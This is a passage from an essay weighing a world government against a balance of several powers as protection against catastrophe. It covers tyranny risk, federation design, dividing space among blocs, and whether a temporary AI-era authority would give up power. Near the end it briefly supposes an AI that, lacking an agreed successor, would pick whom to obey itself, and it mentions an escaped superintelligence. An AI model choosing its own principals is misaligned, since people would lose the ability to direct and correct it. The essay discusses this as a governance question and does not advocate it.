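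Suppose every government has a 20% chance of choosing a disastrous economic policy. Under a world government, there is a 20% chance that everyone suffers. With ten governments choosing independently, the average person's risk is still 20%, but the chance that all ten fail together is about one in ten million, and the countries that failed can copy the others.

The advantage reverses if one country's mistake can destroy all the others. The chance that at least one of ten governments makes the mistake is 89%, compared with 20% for a single government. Much of the disagreement about world government therefore depends on whether the worst mistakes would stay local. The effects of a bad pension system would stay local, but an engineered plague or an escaped superintelligence would probably spread. This is a reason to put a world authority in charge of a few technologies, but not of everything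 else.

#### Comparing the dangers

In a post on Econlib (2008), Caplan warned that people who want a world government to prevent other catastrophes could be preparing the way for a worse one. By his own estimates, replacing many countries with one would raise the risk of long-lasting totalitarianism from 0.1% to 25%. If such a regime would be as bad as human extinction, a world authority that removed every risk of extinction would be worth having only if those risks came to more than about 0.03% a year, or roughly 25% over a thousand years. If it removed only half of the risk, the threshold would be about 0.13% a year.

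In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe at one in six over the next century, or about 0.18% a year, which is above both thresholds. But he attributed most of that risk to AI, and a world authority that built AI might not remove it. He also thought existential risk was unusually high in this period, whereas the risk of tyranny would last as long as the authority did. On these assumptions, an authority that really was temporary would look much better than a permanent one.

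### Could a federation avoid despotism?

Supporters of a world federation reply that Kant and Caplan are describing a badly designed government. A federation could leave most decisions to its member countries and give its own legislature, courts and executive separate powers. James Madison argued in 1787 that a large republic could be safer than a small one, because it would contain so many different groups that no single one could easily dominate. India's record gives his argument some support, since the country has governed a huge and varied population democratically for most of its history. When Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties in 1975, voters removed her less than two years later.

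A reader of Econlib (2005) argued that a planned world federation would be safer than one that grew out of conquest. It would have no foreign enemy to justify emergency powers, and no large army for a dictator to take over. Another reader answered that governments already often ignore constitutional limits, and would do so more readily if their subjects could not leave. A world government could also use terrorists, separatists or unsafe AI to justify emergency powers.

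Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than today's system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger would come later, when no free country remained outside. History has few examples of stable federations decaying in this way, which weakens his reply. Still, even a 0.1% chance each year of losing democracy for good would add up to 63% over a thousand years.

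A world authority could give its members a right to leave. Britain left the European Union in 2020 without a war because the treaty allowed it to. But an authority that existed to stop dangerous technology couldn't let a country leave and then build it. Members might be free to leave the common market or the courts, but not the inspections. The inspectors would therefore need strong limits, such as a narrow list of things to look for and judges from countries they didn't control.

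In *The controversial case for a world government*, Koenig-Archibugi argues that a single world government need not bring tyranny and may be more plausible than people think. If so, how it came about would still matter. Jean-Jacques Rousseau admired an eighteenth-century plan for a European federation, but he expected that only a revolution could create it and feared that the revolution might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent for ages. A world authority created through an AI race would raise the same concern.

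### Several powers instead of one

With a balance among several powers, people would still have somewhere to flee and other governments to compare with their own. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China make a deal that aims to maintain such a balance through inspections and limits on growth.

Caplan warns that a few large blocs could be almost as dangerous as one world government if all of them were totalitarian. In George Orwell's novel *1984*, three such states fight endlessly, and none shows its people a better life. Having more countries makes it more likely that at least one will liberalise. If each dictatorship had a 5% chance of liberalising in a given decade, the chance that at least one of three would do so is 14%. For 100 dictatorships, it is over 99%.

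The powers could also divide space between them. Each might accept a fixed share because even a small one would be enormous. One per cent of the sun's energy is more than 20 million times what reaches the Earth. A government that mainly wanted security and comfort for its people would gain very little by fighting for the rest.

A bloc's share could also become home to vast numbers of people who had no part in the treaty. Suppose the settled solar system eventually held a million times today's population, and a tenth of those people lived in a dictatorship's share. The dictator would rule about 800 trillion people, and the other blocs would have promised not to interfere. If AI also made the regime permanent, the treaty would have secured peace for its signatories by abandoning everyone born under the dictatorship.

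The people in that share might live well, and the alternative could be a war that killed billions or a dictator who controlled everything. These are serious reasons to accept a division, but the other blocs could accept one without promising never to interfere. The blocs could make each share conditional on a right to emigrate, or ban torture and slavery everywhere. They would need inspectors and some common force to enforce those rules. This arrangement would resemble a very limited world authority, and it would be just as difficult to keep limited.

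A shorter-term agreement would carry less risk. Blocs could divide the resources they expect to use in the next 20 years and leave the rest unclaimed. But the fastest-growing bloc would then negotiate the next agreement from a stronger position, so slower-growing blocs would have a reason to insist on permanent shares now.

### Would a temporary authority step down?

Forethought supports an interim authority because designing a good world government is very hard, and people would probably do it better after more thought and with help from AGI. The original terms might also become unsuitable over time. For example, fixed votes could end up giving some people far more influence than others.

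However, the interim authority would control the AI that gave the advice. It could also make decisions that would be hard to undo, such as who owned an asteroid or whether digital people counted as citizens. Members with more votes than their population justified would have strong reason to oppose new terms.

Some rulers given temporary power have given it up, while others have kept it. For about 300 years, Roman dictators took emergency powers for up to six months and generally gave them up. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, after his army had defeated his rivals. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933 let Hitler's government make laws without parliament for four years. By the time the act was due to expire, nobody could refuse to renew it, and Hitler had it extended three times. Communist governments also described their harshest measures as transitional, but Caplan notes that these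 soon became a lasting part of life.

The American-led occupation of Japan ended in 1952. The United States wanted an ally against the Soviet Union, the occupation was expensive, and American officials could go home to their own country. The United States also kept its military bases in Japan. The early Roman dictators returned to a city where they did not control the other magistrates or the citizen soldiers. In both cases, leaving was fairly safe and staying would have had disadvantages. A project with a decisive strategic advantage might lose nothing by staying in power, and its leaders might fear prosecution or revenge if they gave up control.

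A deadline would be more believable if the authority's powers lapsed automatically and members had to vote to extend them. Someone would still have to enforce that rule. If each extension had a 90% chance of passing, the interim authority would have a 59% chance of surviving five deadlines. Requiring a larger majority each time would help if members could vote without fear.

The founders could also make the AI stop obeying the interim board on a fixed date. This would work only if the AI were aligned and nobody could retrain it before then. The founders would need to say whom it should obey next. If members hadn't agreed on a successor, the AI would either shut down, leaving everyone without systems they depended on, or choose one itself.

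Handing over power in stages would show earlier whether the authority was willing to give it up. It could hand over some data centres in its first year, part of the chip supply in its second and command of some military systems in its third, while member countries still had weapons and factories of their own. If it missed the first handover, those countries could still respond. But the stages would have to begin before the authority had a decisive lead, and its leaders would want to delay them for as long as a rival seemed close behind.
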